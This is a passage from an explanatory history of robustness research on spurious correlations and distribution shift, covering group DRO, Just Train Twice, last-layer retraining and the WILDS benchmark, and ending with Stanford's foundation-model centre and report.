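Here n_min is the number of minority examples, n is the total number of examples, σ² is the size of the noise, and the γs are constants. If the minority is small enough, the spurious solution has the smaller sum. The theorem shows that worst-group accuracy is at most one third when N is large, the majority makes up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, and the spurious feature has very little noise. With no noise features and unlimited data, reweighting can achieve more than three quarters. The imbalance assumed in the theorem is far more extreme than in Waterbirds, where about 5% of the training images show an unusual combination.

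In simulations with 3,000 artificial examples, larger models did worse on the worst group only if both the majority was large and the spurious feature was less noisy than the core feature. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledged that real networks may favour a spurious feature for another reason, such as the correct rule being more complicated.

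### Throwing away the majority

The analysis suggested subsampling, or discarding examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest. This leaves 224 of 4,795 photographs in Waterbirds and 3.4% of the training set in CelebA. Yet a large network trained on the CelebA subset reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group and 88.9% on average. The best small network, trained on the full training set with reweighting, reached 74.4% and 88.7%. After subsampling, larger models did better on both measures.

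*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing groups by discarding data lowers the worst-group error of a maximum-margin classifier if the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

These results don't imply that larger models always serve minorities worse. A strong ℓ2 penalty removed much of the damage in the 2020 experiments, though a small model was still the best reweighted model on CelebA. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) limits its description of the finding to reweighted training. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), group DRO lowered the validation loss of Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. A modified version, which gives extra weight only to groups with excess loss and limits that weight, lowered the average loss per group by a further 34.4%.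 The paper's explanation is that a model needs enough capacity to benefit from group weights. These are losses, not accuracies, so they can't be compared directly with the CelebA results, but they are evidence against a general rule that worst-group training fails in large models.

### Just Train Twice

Reweighting and subsampling by group both require a group label for every training example. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, tried to do without these labels. All four authors of the overparameterization study took part. Their method, JTT, makes use of ERM's weakness:

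1. Train a model with ERM and stop early, after 50 passes through the data in the case of Waterbirds.
2. Collect all the training examples that this model gets wrong. They form the error set.
3. Build a new training set in which each example from the error set appears λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second model on the new set with ERM.

The early stop matters because a model trained for too long may make no errors on its training data. A model stopped early has usually learned the shortcut but has not yet memorized the exceptions. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training data.

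About half of the error set consisted of waterbirds on water, where the shortcut works. Liu and colleagues suspected that the first model got these wrong because waterbirds of any kind are only 23% of the training images. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, while replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points. JTT thus appears to work by changing the proportions of the groups, and which individual images it finds matters little.

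The main results, with average accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second, include CivilComments, the task of detecting toxic comments:

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 72.6% | 96.0% / 75.9% | 93.3% / 86.7% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 95.6% / 47.2% | 82.5% / 64.4% | 88.0% / 81.1% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% / 67.9% | 82.0% / 68.0% | 78.6% / 72.6% | 81.4% / 77.7% |
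| CivilComments | 92.6% / 57.4% | 92.5% / 60.5% | 91.1% / 69.3% | 88.9% / 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. The share ranged from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments, where balancing the two labels did about as well as group DRO.

CVaR DRO, which is closely related to the 2018 method for protecting unlabelled groups, minimizes the average loss over a chosen fraction of the examples, those with the highest loss. Like JTT, it gives more weight to difficult examples, but it selects them again at every step. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among the selected examples fluctuated between 1% and 10%. When Liu and colleagues made JTT update its error set every 10 passes, worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when it updated every 50 passes.

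### Labels for tuning

JTT trains without group labels but needs them for tuning. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point T, the factor λ, the learning rate and the regularization strength by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both of the lower figures are below ERM's in the table. Average accuracy favours longer training and weaker regularization, under which reweighting stops working.

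The validation set with group labels can be small. On Waterbirds, JTT reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy with only 119 labelled validation images, but dropped to 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, 993 were enough. This greatly reduces the labelling needed, but someone still has to suspect the shortcut before anyone can label the groups. The researchers left open whether any method could work with wrongly defined groups or none at all.

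### Balancing the data

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked whether such methods were better than simply evening out the data. They balanced either the classes (such as blond and dark hair) or the groups, in each case by discarding examples or by drawing the rarer ones more often. Each method got 50 random combinations of settings, with five runs per combination, and the researchers selected the best by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The results for the worst group were:

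| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | no | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Equal sampling of classes | no | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Equal sampling of groups | yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling of groups | yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
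| Group DRO | yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

JTT lost most of its lead over ERM, mainly because ERM scored higher. ERM reached 79.7% on CelebA here but 47.2% in the JTT paper, although both teams had tuned it for the worst group. This 32.5-point gap between two versions of the same baseline is larger than most of the differences between methods, which suggests that part of the reported progress came from weakly tuned baselines.

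Group DRO's average lead over subsampling shrank to 1.7 points, all of it from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets combined, subsampling was about one point ahead, and each of its passes through the data took about a seventh as long. Subsampling also depended much less on regularization. When the choice was limited to weakly regularized models, its average fell by 1.5 points, compared with 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for equal sampling of groups. This is consistent with the memorization argument that discarding majority examples helps even a network that fits all its training data.

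The result on MultiNLI is the best evidence for group DRO. Negation words occur in only about 7% of the training pairs, so a model has to learn a good deal besides the negation shortcut. Balancing the groups by subsampling removes more than 95% of the data to break a fairly mild correlation. Idrissi and colleagues, who were critics of group DRO, conjectured that it does better than subsampling here because it can adjust the weights less drastically. They recommended trying subsampling first but accepted that more complex methods might be useful in such cases.

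Group labels again mattered most for tuning. Selecting models by average validation accuracy cost group DRO 14.9 points, JTT 19.7 and even subsampling 10.4.

### Retraining the last layer

Both group DRO and JTT train a whole network to avoid the shortcut. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this is often unnecessary. They trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM and tested it on the same birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced data. Even a network trained without any birds on unusual backgrounds reached 94% on grey, against 38.4% on the original test images. The networks had learned to recognize the birds, but their last layer gave too much weight to the background.

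Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), replaces only the network's last layer. It fits the new layer by logistic regression on a small set with groups of equal size, which Kirichenko and colleagues took from the validation data. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, 1.5 points above the published figure for group DRO, and 74.7% on MultiNLI, 3 points below it. On CelebA and CivilComments, the two methods were within a point of each other. DFR required tuning only the strength of one penalty, whereas group DRO requires training the whole network several times.

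This doesn't contradict the memorization study. In its Waterbirds experiment, the features came from a fixed network and only the classifier on top was trained, so the failure occurred in the part that DFR replaces. DFR showed that, at least on these benchmarks, worst-group training isn't needed to learn good features. DFR still needed labels, but Kirichenko and colleagues argued that nearly every rival method already used a labelled validation set for tuning, and that a developer who has such labels should also train on them.

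Retraining the last layer has limits. In artificial images with a digit in one half and a photograph of a car or truck in the other, the digit was much easier to learn. When the digit predicted the label perfectly during training, the networks did not learn the vehicle features well enough for a new last layer to make full use of them.

### Other kinds of shift

Nearly all these results came from the same four datasets. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, including chest X-rays and clinical notes, using more than 10,000 trained models. Its benchmark, SubpopBench, distinguishes among spurious correlations, rare classes, attributes that are rare in the training data and attributes that are absent from it. The methods generally improved on ERM for spurious correlations and rare classes, but they helped little with rare attributes and not at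 all with absent ones.

The case for retraining only the last layer also has limits, because ERM's features are not always good enough. Balancing the data for the classifier alone raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlations and 11.9 points with rare classes. With rare attributes it gave no improvement, while balancing the data used to learn the features gave a gain of 1.1 points.

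In the main comparison, average worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ERM, 60.1% for JTT, 64.5% for group DRO and 66.2% for DFR. No method had group labels in this test, so group DRO and DFR used the classes as their groups. The comparison therefore does not show that group DRO is worse than DFR. When Yang and colleagues supplied group labels for training, group DRO improved greatly, while ERM and JTT did not benefit.

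They also found a partial substitute for group labels in tuning, which was to choose the stopping point by accuracy on the worst *class*. Across six datasets, this scored an average of 1.8 points lower than choosing by true worst-group accuracy, while choosing by overall accuracy scored 15.0 points lower. The substitute is less reliable where a group is a small part of a class, as with blond men in CelebA, where the gap was 5.0 points.

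Worst-group accuracy can be misleading. On several datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of the examples they assigned to some class did not belong to it. In medical diagnosis, this could mean more false alarms.

### An unsettled comparison

The ranking of methods depends on the choice of benchmarks. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that DFR was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in varied contexts. Group DRO had the best average over all their benchmarks, but simple resampling ranked first after they removed the benchmarks that failed their validity tests. Resampling beat group DRO on six of nine datasets, though by less than 0.2 points on two of them.

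The benchmarks that Bell and colleagues rejected included MultiNLI, where group DRO had its clearest win. They argued that a valid benchmark should rank methods much as other benchmarks do when spurious correlations make their tasks similarly difficult, and MultiNLI did not meet this standard. Their verdict is open to doubt because most of the other benchmarks consist of images, and they noted that their measure of difficulty cannot be compared between an image network and a language model.

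Recent comparisons often reuse old numbers. The group DRO figures for Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI in the JTT and DFR papers match those published in 2019, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also uses the 2019 figures for Waterbirds and CelebA. When Idrissi and colleagues reran group DRO on Waterbirds, they got 87.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with the published 91.4%. Differences of one or two points from the published figure therefore mean little. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, methods that use explanations of a network's predictions improved worst-group accuracy more than either group DRO or DFR.

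The evidence about labels is more consistent. Some researchers had reported that retraining the last layer helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training set, which would make group labels unnecessary. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples separately in the training and held-out data. Retraining clearly improved on ERM only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. An earlier success on Waterbirds had used part of the validation set, which is more balanced than the training set. Another method had given more weight to held-out examples that the first model got wrong, which balances the groups indirectly, much as JTT does. Hill and colleagues concluded that DFR, which uses balanced, labelled groups, is probably the upper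 limit for last-layer methods without group labels.

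## WILDS, a benchmark of shifts met in practice

In December 2020, Koh and colleagues released WILDS to test training methods on shifts that pathologists, ecologists and other users of machine learning already faced, unlike the constructed shift in Waterbirds. They worked with specialists who had collected the original data, several of whom became co-authors. A workshop version had seven datasets, and the published benchmark has ten.

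### Ten datasets and three criteria

A WILDS dataset had to meet three criteria. The shift had to make standard models perform much worse. The training-test split and the measure of success had to reflect a real use, which the researchers worked out with experts in each field. The problem also had to be potentially solvable, since no model can cope with every conceivable shift. Koh and colleagues therefore chose datasets with several training domains and labeled each training example with its domain, so that a method could learn what varies between domains and what stays the same.

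In the mixture notation, the training and test data share the domains Pₖ but have different weights, qₖᵗʳᵃⁱⁿ and qₖᵗᵉˢᵗ. In domain generalization, every domain in the test data has a training weight of zero.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Domains | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | animal species in a photograph | 323 camera traps | new domains |
| Camelyon17 | tumour in a piece of tissue | 5 hospitals | new domains |
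| RxRx1 | genetic treatment that cells received | 51 experimental batches | new domains |
| OGB-MolPCBA | biochemical activity of a molecule | 120,084 molecular scaffolds | new domains |
| GlobalWheat | position of wheat heads in a field | 47 imaging sessions | new domains |
| CivilComments | whether a comment is toxic | mentions of 8 identities | known groups |
| FMoW | land use in a satellite image | 16 years, 5 regions | both |
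| PovertyMap | wealth of an area, from a satellite image | 23 countries, urban or rural | both |
| Amazon | star rating of a review | reviewers | both |
| Py150 | next token in a program | 8,421 code repositories | both |

CivilComments is the only dataset with purely a subpopulation shift, the problem group DRO addresses. The other nine all involve domains absent from training.

### Tumours, wildlife and toxic comments

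Camelyon17 contains about 450,000 images from 50 slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model has to decide whether the central 32 by 32 pixels of each 96 by 96 pixel image contain tumour tissue. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation data and the fifth the test data. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth for testing because its images looked the most distinctive. Earlier research suggests that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue. Half of the images in each split show a tumour, so average accuracy is a reasonable measure.

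A network trained with ERM reached 93.2% on new images from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the validation hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital. The validation figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers stopped training when accuracy there was highest. The test figure is an average over ten training runs that differed only in random seed, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Some runs did well at the test hospital, but results from the other four hospitals did not reliably identify them, so a developer without labelled images from the test hospital could not have known which network to use.

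iWildCam contains 203,029 photographs from camera traps, fixed cameras that heat or movement sets off. There are 182 classes, one of which is "empty" and accounts for about a third of the photographs. The training set covers 243 traps, the validation set 32 others and the test set another 48. Each trap has its own background, light and camera angle, and its own regular animals, so a network can learn to associate a species with a place.

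The measure for iWildCam is macro F1. For each species, precision p is the share of the model's identifications that are correct, and recall r is the share of that species' photographs that the model finds. The F1 score is 2pr/(p + r), and macro F1 is its average over all species, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones and empty frames. Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 because rare and endangered species are the most important to monitor. With ERM, macro F1 fell from 47.0 at the training traps to 31.0 at new ones, while average accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. Much of the drop in macro F1 therefore seems to come from the less common species, although both measures also depend on which animals appear in each split.

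CivilComments consists of 448,000 comments on online articles. At least ten crowd workers rated each comment for toxicity, and the majority decided the label. Crowd workers also noted whether a comment mentioned any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. The groups are based on these mentions, not on the writer's identity.

Koh and colleagues combined each identity with each label to form 16 overlapping groups, such as non-toxic comments that mention Muslims. Separating the labels matters because a model could have the same overall accuracy on two identities while wrongly flagging non-toxic comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other. An ERM model classified 92.2% of all comments correctly but only 56.0% of those in its worst group. It did worse on toxic comments, a minority of the data, than on non-toxic ones.

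### Realistic shifts that the benchmark left out

The first criterion excluded several realistic shifts. Koh and colleagues trained models to list the kinds of objects, such as buses and traffic lights, in a large set of driving photographs. Accuracy was 87.1% on a mixture of day and night photographs and 89.7% on photographs taken outside daylight hours. Models trained on photographs from New York scored 87.9% there and 86.9% in California. On Amazon reviews, models trained on data up to 2013 scored at most 1.1 points lower on later years than models trained on data from those later years.

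Other datasets had large differences that did not come from a shift. One contained records of people New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. When the model's threshold was set to find 60% of all weapons, 13.5% of the Black pedestrians it flagged had one, compared with 36.2% of the White pedestrians. Training only on stops of Black pedestrians did not help (13.1%), and Black and Hispanic people already made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues, who stressed that they opposed the policing policy, suspected that biased policing had made the records for some groups noisier. Giving those groups more weight in training would not remove the noise.

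In a dataset on where proteins bind to DNA, models performed worse on new cell types. But the researchers could not train a model that fitted all cell types even with data from each, so a better training method alone would probably not have solved the problem.

These exclusions make sense for a benchmark of training methods, which needs problems that such methods might solve. But they mean that WILDS cannot show how often realistic shifts hurt models, because its makers selected shifts that do. The driving result may depend on the task, since earlier studies found that the same kinds of shift did hurt models that had to locate or outline objects.

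Koh and colleagues also excluded feedback loops, in which a model's behaviour changes the data it later receives, and cited the 2018 study of users who leave a service as an example. They left out speech recognition, one of that study's motivating examples, because they lacked suitable public data. Researchers had found higher error rates for Black speakers in commercial systems, but the training data for those systems are not public, and the public speech datasets had other shortcomings.

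The WILDS scores also don't measure whether a model can detect when it is likely to be wrong, which was the other half of the goal set out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Koh and colleagues suggested extending the benchmark to let a model abstain and leave a case to a pathologist or moderator. They warned that abstaining is not an easy remedy, citing evidence that it can worsen performance on minority groups in toxicity detection.

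### What to compare the drop with

Measuring how much a shift lowers performance requires an estimate of how well the model would do without it. Researchers usually get this by testing the same model on new data from the training domains. Koh and colleagues argued that this mixes the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the test data. They gave the example of GlobalWheat, where the training images show European fields and the test images come from other parts of the world, such as North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to detect. If the test regions are harder, a model will do worse there even if it was trained only on images from those regions.

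Let A(P → Q) be the accuracy on distribution Q of a model trained on P. The usual gap then has two parts:

A(train → train) − A(train → test) = [A(train → train) − A(test → test)] + [A(test → test) − A(train → test)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty, and the second is the effect of the shift. To measure the effect of the shift alone, researchers have to keep the test data fixed and change the training data.

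The distinction makes a large difference for wheat. A follow-up paper, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021), reported that ERM scored 77.8% in-distribution and 50.5% on the test sessions, a gap of 27 points. Koh and colleagues had earlier trained a model with some images from the test regions, and it scored 63.3% on the remaining test images. A model trained without those images scored 49.6%, only about 14 points lower. Roughly half of the 27-point gap therefore appears to come from the test images being harder.

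The ideal comparison needs as much labelled training data from the test domains as from the original ones, and no WILDS dataset has that much. Koh and colleagues settled for four substitutes:

- **Mixed training:** they replaced part of the training data with data from the test domains and tested on the rest. This may understate the gap, because the model has to fit both kinds of data at once.
- **Training domains:** they tested on new data from the training domains. This is reasonable for iWildCam and Py150, where a random draw decided which of the many domains went into the test set, so that neither side should be harder on average.
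- **Average:** for groups that were too small to train on separately, they compared the worst results with the average over all the data.
- **Random split:** for molecules, they followed earlier work and shuffled all the data before dividing them.

The results for ERM were:

| Dataset | Measure | ID comparison | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | macro F1 | training domains | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
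| Camelyon17 | average accuracy | training domains | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| RxRx1 | average accuracy | mixed training | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | average precision | random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
| GlobalWheat | average accuracy per session | mixed training | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| CivilComments | worst-group accuracy | average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| FMoW | accuracy in the worst region | mixed training | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
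| PovertyMap | correlation, worse of urban and rural | mixed training | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Amazon | accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Py150 | accuracy on class and method names | training domains | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

The two largest gaps come from the weaker comparisons. For Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues also tried mixed training by moving one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so this comparison gives a gap of 12 points instead of 23. They considered the 12-point gap an underestimate because one slide is very little training data. The improvement does show that the test hospital's images are not simply too hard to classify.

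No such check was possible for CivilComments, because some groups appear in too few training comments to train a good separate model. Fewer than 4% of the comments mention Black people, for example. Crowd workers may also disagree more often about comments on some identities, in which case no model could reach 92.2% on every group. Some of the 36-point gap may therefore be unrelated to the proportions of the groups.

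Shifts can also reinforce each other. On FMoW, accuracy differed little between regions until the researchers tested on images from later years, so a fairness test on data from the training years would have missed the gap.

### Standard training and its rivals

Koh and colleagues compared ERM with three methods that use the domain of each training example. CORAL adds a penalty when a network's internal features have different means and covariances in different domains. On Camelyon17, this should discourage features that reflect a hospital's stain. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalizes features for which the best final classifier differs from one domain to another. The third method was group DRO, with each hospital or camera trap as a group. The OOD results, on the same measures as before, were:

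| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
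| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

(The ERM figure for GlobalWheat differs from the one in the previous table because the mixed comparison required a slightly different test set.)

The specialized methods beat ERM in only 4 of 28 comparisons, three of them on CivilComments. Even there, the group structure contributed little. Group DRO reached 70.0% with four groups, one for each combination of the label and whether the comment mentions Black people. A model trained by sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often reached 69.2%, a difference well within the variation between runs. CORAL and IRM, whose implementations relied on sampling the same four groups equally, did no better than that sampling alone (66.2%).

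Error rates also still differed between identities after the worst-group score improved. When Koh and colleagues used group DRO to balance only the two labels, the models still wrongly flagged about 28% of the harmless comments that mention Black people, compared with 7% of those that mention Christians. Adding mentions of Black people to the group definition slightly improved results for those comments but worsened results for some others, such as harmless comments that mention LGBTQ people.

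The comparison somewhat favored ERM. Koh and colleagues generally tuned the learning rate and regularization for ERM, then reused those settings for the other methods, adjusting only the penalty strengths for CORAL and IRM. Group DRO kept its default step size. In the 2019 experiments, group DRO had often needed much stronger regularization than ERM, yet the iWildCam networks had no ℓ2 penalty and relied only on early stopping, which can serve the same purpose. Better settings might have raised some of group DRO's scores, but they would not have provided any information about unseen camera traps.

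Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier. They suspected that comparisons of published methods were unfair because each team used its own datasets, networks and ways of choosing a final model. In their testbed, DomainBed, they ran nine algorithms on seven datasets under the same conditions, with three ways of choosing the model. Carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art on all seven datasets. They also argued that a domain generalization method is incomplete unless its makers specify how to choose among the models it produces, since the developer has no labelled data from the domain where the model will run.

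DomainBed includes shifts unlike those in WILDS, such as the one from cartoons to photographs, so the agreement between the two studies is fairly strong evidence that ERM was hard to beat. Their results differed on how best to choose a model. On DomainBed, validation data from the training domains led to better OOD results than data from a separate domain. On WILDS, data from separate domains worked at least as well, and on Camelyon17 it gave 70.3% instead of 65.8%. Koh and colleagues suggested that the difference might arise because WILDS has many more domains, which also tend to be more alike.

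*Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021) examined iWildCam and FMoW and found that minor changes to the training settings improved the ERM baseline by a relatively large margin, mainly on FMoW. On iWildCam, validation scores predicted test scores only weakly, which makes it hard to tell which changes help. Idrissi and colleagues also found that tuning improved ERM on the older worst-group benchmarks.

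Koh and colleagues were nevertheless optimistic, for two reasons. First, the methods they tested had mostly been developed for other problems. CORAL originally assumed access to unlabelled data from the new domain, and group DRO assumes that the groups are known. Second, WILDS offered far more training domains than earlier benchmarks and included information about each one, which future methods might use.

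### Adding unlabelled data

WILDS 2.0, released in December 2021, tested the use of unlabelled data. Hospitals accumulate many slides that no pathologist has annotated, and satellites photograph countries where no one has surveyed wealth. Sagawa and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets, making each of them 3 to 13 times larger. They left out Py150, because its labels are the next tokens in the code and so are always available, and RxRx1, because unlabelled data are not typically available for its task. The labelled data and the metrics stayed the same, so earlier results remained comparable.

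The unlabelled examples came from whichever domains were realistic for the task. For Camelyon17, they included images from the test hospital, though not the ones used for scoring. For iWildCam, they came from 3,215 additional camera traps, none in the test set.

The researchers tested three families of methods. The first, which includes CORAL, makes features similar across domains. The second is self-training, in which a model labels new examples and learns from those labels. In Noisy Student, a fully trained "teacher" assigns the labels and a "student" learns from them using altered images, while FixMatch renews the labels at every step. The third family first trains a network on an artificial task that needs no labels. SwAV learns to assign altered versions of the same image to the same cluster, and masked language modelling predicts hidden words.

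For each dataset, the table gives the OOD result of ERM, of the best method that used unlabelled data and, where the true labels were available, of ERM trained on those as well:

| Dataset | ERM | Best with unlabelled data | ERM with the added labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 82.0 | 91.4 (SwAV) | – |
| FMoW | 34.8 | 37.8 (Noisy Student) | 58.7 |
| iWildCam | 32.2 | 32.1 (Noisy Student) | 44.0 |
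| PovertyMap | 0.49 | 0.45 (SwAV) | – |
| GlobalWheat | 50.5 | 49.3 (Noisy Student) | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 28.3 | 27.5 (Noisy Student) | – |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 66.9 (Pseudo-Label, another form of self-training) | 69.4 |
| Amazon | 54.2 | 53.9 (masked language modelling) | 56.4 |

The middle column has an advantage because the best method was chosen after seeing the test results, yet only Camelyon17 and FMoW show a clear gain. Sagawa and colleagues tuned every method separately and ran more than 600 experiments. They also checked their implementations on an established benchmark where a model must adapt from photographs to sketches, and every method they checked except CORAL beat ERM. FixMatch did very well on the sketches but scored 71.0% on Camelyon17, 11 points below ERM, so doing well on the older benchmark did not reliably predict doing well at a new hospital.

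Camelyon17 is the benchmark's clearest success. ERM without data augmentation scored 70.8%. Randomly changing the training images, including their colours, raised this to 82.0% without any unlabelled data, probably because the changes imitate differences in staining. SwAV then reached 91.4%, close to its in-distribution accuracy of 92.3%. This result depends on having images from the new hospital before training and on augmentations that suit the problem. Sagawa and colleagues knew of no equally well-developed augmentations for text or molecules.

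The last column helps explain the failures. On iWildCam, labels for photographs from the additional traps raised macro F1 by 12 points, even though the test used different traps, so the extra photographs contained useful information that the other methods failed to extract. On CivilComments, labels for about 1.5 million more comments raised worst-group accuracy by less than three points, to 69.4%, while average accuracy was 89.9%. More data of the same kind did little for the worst-off group, which is consistent with the earlier work on spurious correlations.

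### The leaderboard and later use

The main WILDS leaderboard was for training algorithms. Koh and colleagues asked entrants to use the standard networks and no outside data, so that any gain would come from the algorithm. They planned a separate leaderboard for other approaches, such as new network designs and pretraining on more data. In a July 2021 blog post, the Stanford AI Lab reported that an algorithm called Fish led on several datasets. Fish looks for network updates that improve performance in different domains at once.

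Later gains on iWildCam came mostly from the other approaches. In Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a compilation of published results, FLYP has the best macro F1, 46.0, from December 2022. It fine-tunes a pretrained model with the same objective used in pretraining. Model Soups, which averages the parameters of several fine-tuned models, is second at 43.3, and plain ERM on a large vision transformer is third at 41.4. The best listed CORAL variant scored 34.6, in August 2023. Using a larger pretrained network with standard training thus helped more than using an algorithm designed for new domains.

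The gap between scores at the training camera traps and at new ones has narrowed only slightly. Wizwand's *Wildlife Species Classification on WILDS-iWildCam ID (test)* lists a macro F1 of 59.9 for FLYP at the training traps, 14 points above its score at new ones. For ERM in 2020, the difference was 16 points. FLYP scores much higher than ERM on both sets of traps, but its score still drops by nearly a quarter at new ones.

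Development of WILDS seems to have stopped without an announcement. As of July 2026, the website listed no update after version 2.0. In April 2025, the software index Ecosyste.ms dated the last code change to 26 January 2024, but the project's contact page describes the benchmark as under active development. HELM's maintainers, by contrast, published a policy when they stopped adding features.

Individual datasets have stayed in use longer than the benchmark as a whole. HELM adopted CivilComments in 2022, and in April 2026 Wizwand's *group robustness* list had 40 results for it, more than for any other dataset shown there. This is only weak evidence of current use, since the list does not show when researchers ran the experiments. Its ranking is also unreliable, because it puts IRM first with 67%, although group DRO had reached 70.0% in 2020.

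iWildCam and RxRx1 also appear in Wizwand's *image recognition*, where general-purpose pretrained models such as DINOv2 hold the top scores. That list gives a single accuracy for each dataset, with no in-distribution result beside it. A reader can see which model recognizes the most animals, but not how much any of them loses at a new camera trap.

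## The foundation-model report and the turn to pretraining

Large pretrained networks accounted for most of the later gains on iWildCam. Liang and many of his colleagues turned to these networks in 2021, while they were still extending WILDS.

### A centre and a name

In March 2021, students, faculty and researchers at Stanford formed an informal group to discuss large pretrained models. Some wanted to use the models in fields such as healthcare and law, and others were concerned about ethics or economics. The group grew into the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), with Liang as director. According to Stanford HAI's announcement of 18 August 2021, *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)*, the center brought together more than 175 researchers from over ten departments. Companies had most of the expertise and computing power needed to train such models,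 and often did not release their data or code. CRFM therefore planned to develop open tools and principles for training and evaluating the models. The work on evaluation later led to HELM.

The centre introduced foundation models in a report of some 200 pages, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). More than 100 people wrote it, aiming to give a fuller picture than the existing piecemeal literature. Its 26 sections cover the models' capabilities, applications, technology and effects on society. Developers generally train foundation models without human labels. The report's examples were BERT and GPT-3, which learn from text by predicting words, and CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions.

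"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" used two words, emergence and homogenization, to explain why these models mattered. Emergence means that abilities arise in training without anyone designing them, as when GPT-3 turned out to be able to perform tasks described in its prompt. Homogenization means that developers build many applications on the same few models, so an improvement or a flaw in one model can affect every application built on it. This gave robustness researchers a reason to work on the shared model instead of on each application.

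In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang (2021) recounted how the centre chose the term "foundation model". Its members debated for several weeks and held a tournament among candidates such as "base model", "platform model" and "pluripotent model". "Language model" was too narrow, since some of the models work with images or other data. They settled on "foundation" because a foundation is unfinished until someone builds on it, and because it has to be solid. Bommasani and colleagues had stressed that nobody yet knew how trustworthy the existing foundation models were.

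### What pretraining was expected to fix

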